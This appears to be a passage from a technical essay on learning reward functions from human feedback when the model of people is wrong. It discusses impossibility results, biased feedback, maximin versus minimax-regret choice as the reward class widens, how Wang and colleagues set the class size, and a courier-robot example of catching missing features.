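With a class this wide, no policy can guarantee a regret below half the largest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work. Let M be the largest regret that any policy has under any reward function in the class, and suppose policy Y has that regret under R. Under R, any policy X either falls short of the best policy by at least M/2 or beats Y by at least M/2. In the second case, Y beats X by the same amount under −R, which is also in the class. So X has a regret of at least M/2 under R or −R. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs some assumptions about people that observation can't supply.

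The same difficulty appears on a smaller scale in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), which studies feedback that is biased in an unknown fraction of cases. Suppose that in those cases people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time. A may be better and people usually right, or B may be better and people usually wrong. Gaikwad proves a lower limit on the learner's loss that shrinks as the number of questions grows, and argues that knowing which cases are affected solves the problem. But in this example people choose A 60% of the time whichever answer is better, so even a learner who knows which cases are affected can't tell from those choices which answer is better. The learner would also have to know the direction of the bias, or check some of the answers in another way.

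Simulations can show how much damage a wrong model does, because the researchers know the true rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming Boltzmann rationality for a biased person hurt the learner much more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a poor reward nearby because she can't see a better one further away, and the learner concludes that she likes the two about equally. *MAVRL* (2026), which presents a method that learns from several types of feedback, tests what happens when simulated people compare options with β = 0.01 while the learner assumes β = 5. Other tests corrupt the demonstrations, the ratings or the assumption about how readily people stop the agent, separately and together. Testing each type separately is useful because, with hard constraints, a single badly modelled type can rule out the true reward function.

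### When the class is too large

Widening the class makes it more likely to include the true values, but it also leaves fewer options dominated. In the extreme case that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the class contains −R for every R. Because −R reverses R's ranking of the options, nothing is dominated unless every option is equally good under every candidate.

Worst-case rules still give an answer, but a less useful one. Suppose we score each policy by its gain over a reference policy, and the class is so wide that for every other policy, some candidate ranks the reference policy higher. Every other policy then has a worst case below zero, while the reference policy scores zero, so maximin always chooses the reference policy. If the courier's reference policy is to stay in the depot, one candidate that penalizes only noise is enough to keep the robot there. The veto argument therefore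 needs a second condition, that the class should veto few policies that the true values would not.

Minimax regret behaves differently as the class grows. Wang and colleagues start from a learned reward model and let the class include every reward function whose scores for the responses to a prompt differ from the learned scores by at most δ in total. For three responses with learned scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.3, their formulas give these probabilities of choosing each response:

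| δ | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.5 | 70%, 30%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 2 | 48%, 38%, 13% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 20 | 35%, 34%, 31% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

As δ grows, maximin and minimax regret both move towards choosing at random, but minimax regret keeps using the learned ranking at larger values of δ. Wang and colleagues prove that if this ranking is correct, minimax regret does at least as well as maximin for every δ. Neither rule is useful when δ is very large, because a language model that chose uniformly among all possible responses would write gibberish.

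They also trained a small language model against one reward model and scored it with a separate, larger one, which stood in for human preferences. The largest gains in score over the starting model during training were 1.43 for minimax regret, 0.79 for maximin, and 1.27 for the better of two ordinary training methods. A cruder version of the minimax-regret method gained only 1.17, so the result depends partly on the implementation. The regret bounds assume that the true reward function is in the class, but the experiment is evidence that the method can help even when nobody has checked that assumption.

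### Choosing the size

Wang and colleagues score a sample of the starting model's responses with both reward models and use the average disagreement as the starting value of δ. They then increase δ as training moves the policy away from the starting model. This fits the inequality above, in which the possible error grows with KL divergence. Their method also has an advantage over a class of weights on known features, because changing the score of a single response can represent a harm that nobody listed. However, the sample reveals only the errors that the starting model's responses trigger. They also tuned other settings using a stronger reward model, whereas a developer would need new human judgements.

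When the class comes from constraints, the designer controls its size by deciding how suboptimal each demonstrator might be and how often people's answers might be wrong. If no reward function satisfies all the constraints, at least one assumption must be false. But false assumptions can also go undetected, since the traveller's answers were perfectly consistent with the wrong value of β. Increasing the allowance for mistakes until some reward function fits is also unsafe, because it stops at the smallest class that fits the data, which may still exclude the truth.

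We can also ask how large an error in the weights on known features would reverse the choice, as with policies X and Y. This test fails for the short cut, because no positive weights on speed and battery use would make the usual route better.

The commenter who proposed the veto argument suggests a method that could catch a missing feature. Before carrying out an unusual plan, the agent tries to construct a new candidate reward function that fits all the feedback so far but makes the plan disastrous. The courier robot's owner has never seen it drive on a pavement, so a penalty for doing so is consistent with the feedback. The robot could invent such a penalty for almost any new plan, so if it treated each one as a veto, it could try almost nothing new. It would be better to use the penalties to choose questions, such as asking the owner about pavements before taking the short cut. The robot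 could still miss a harm that its sensors can't detect.
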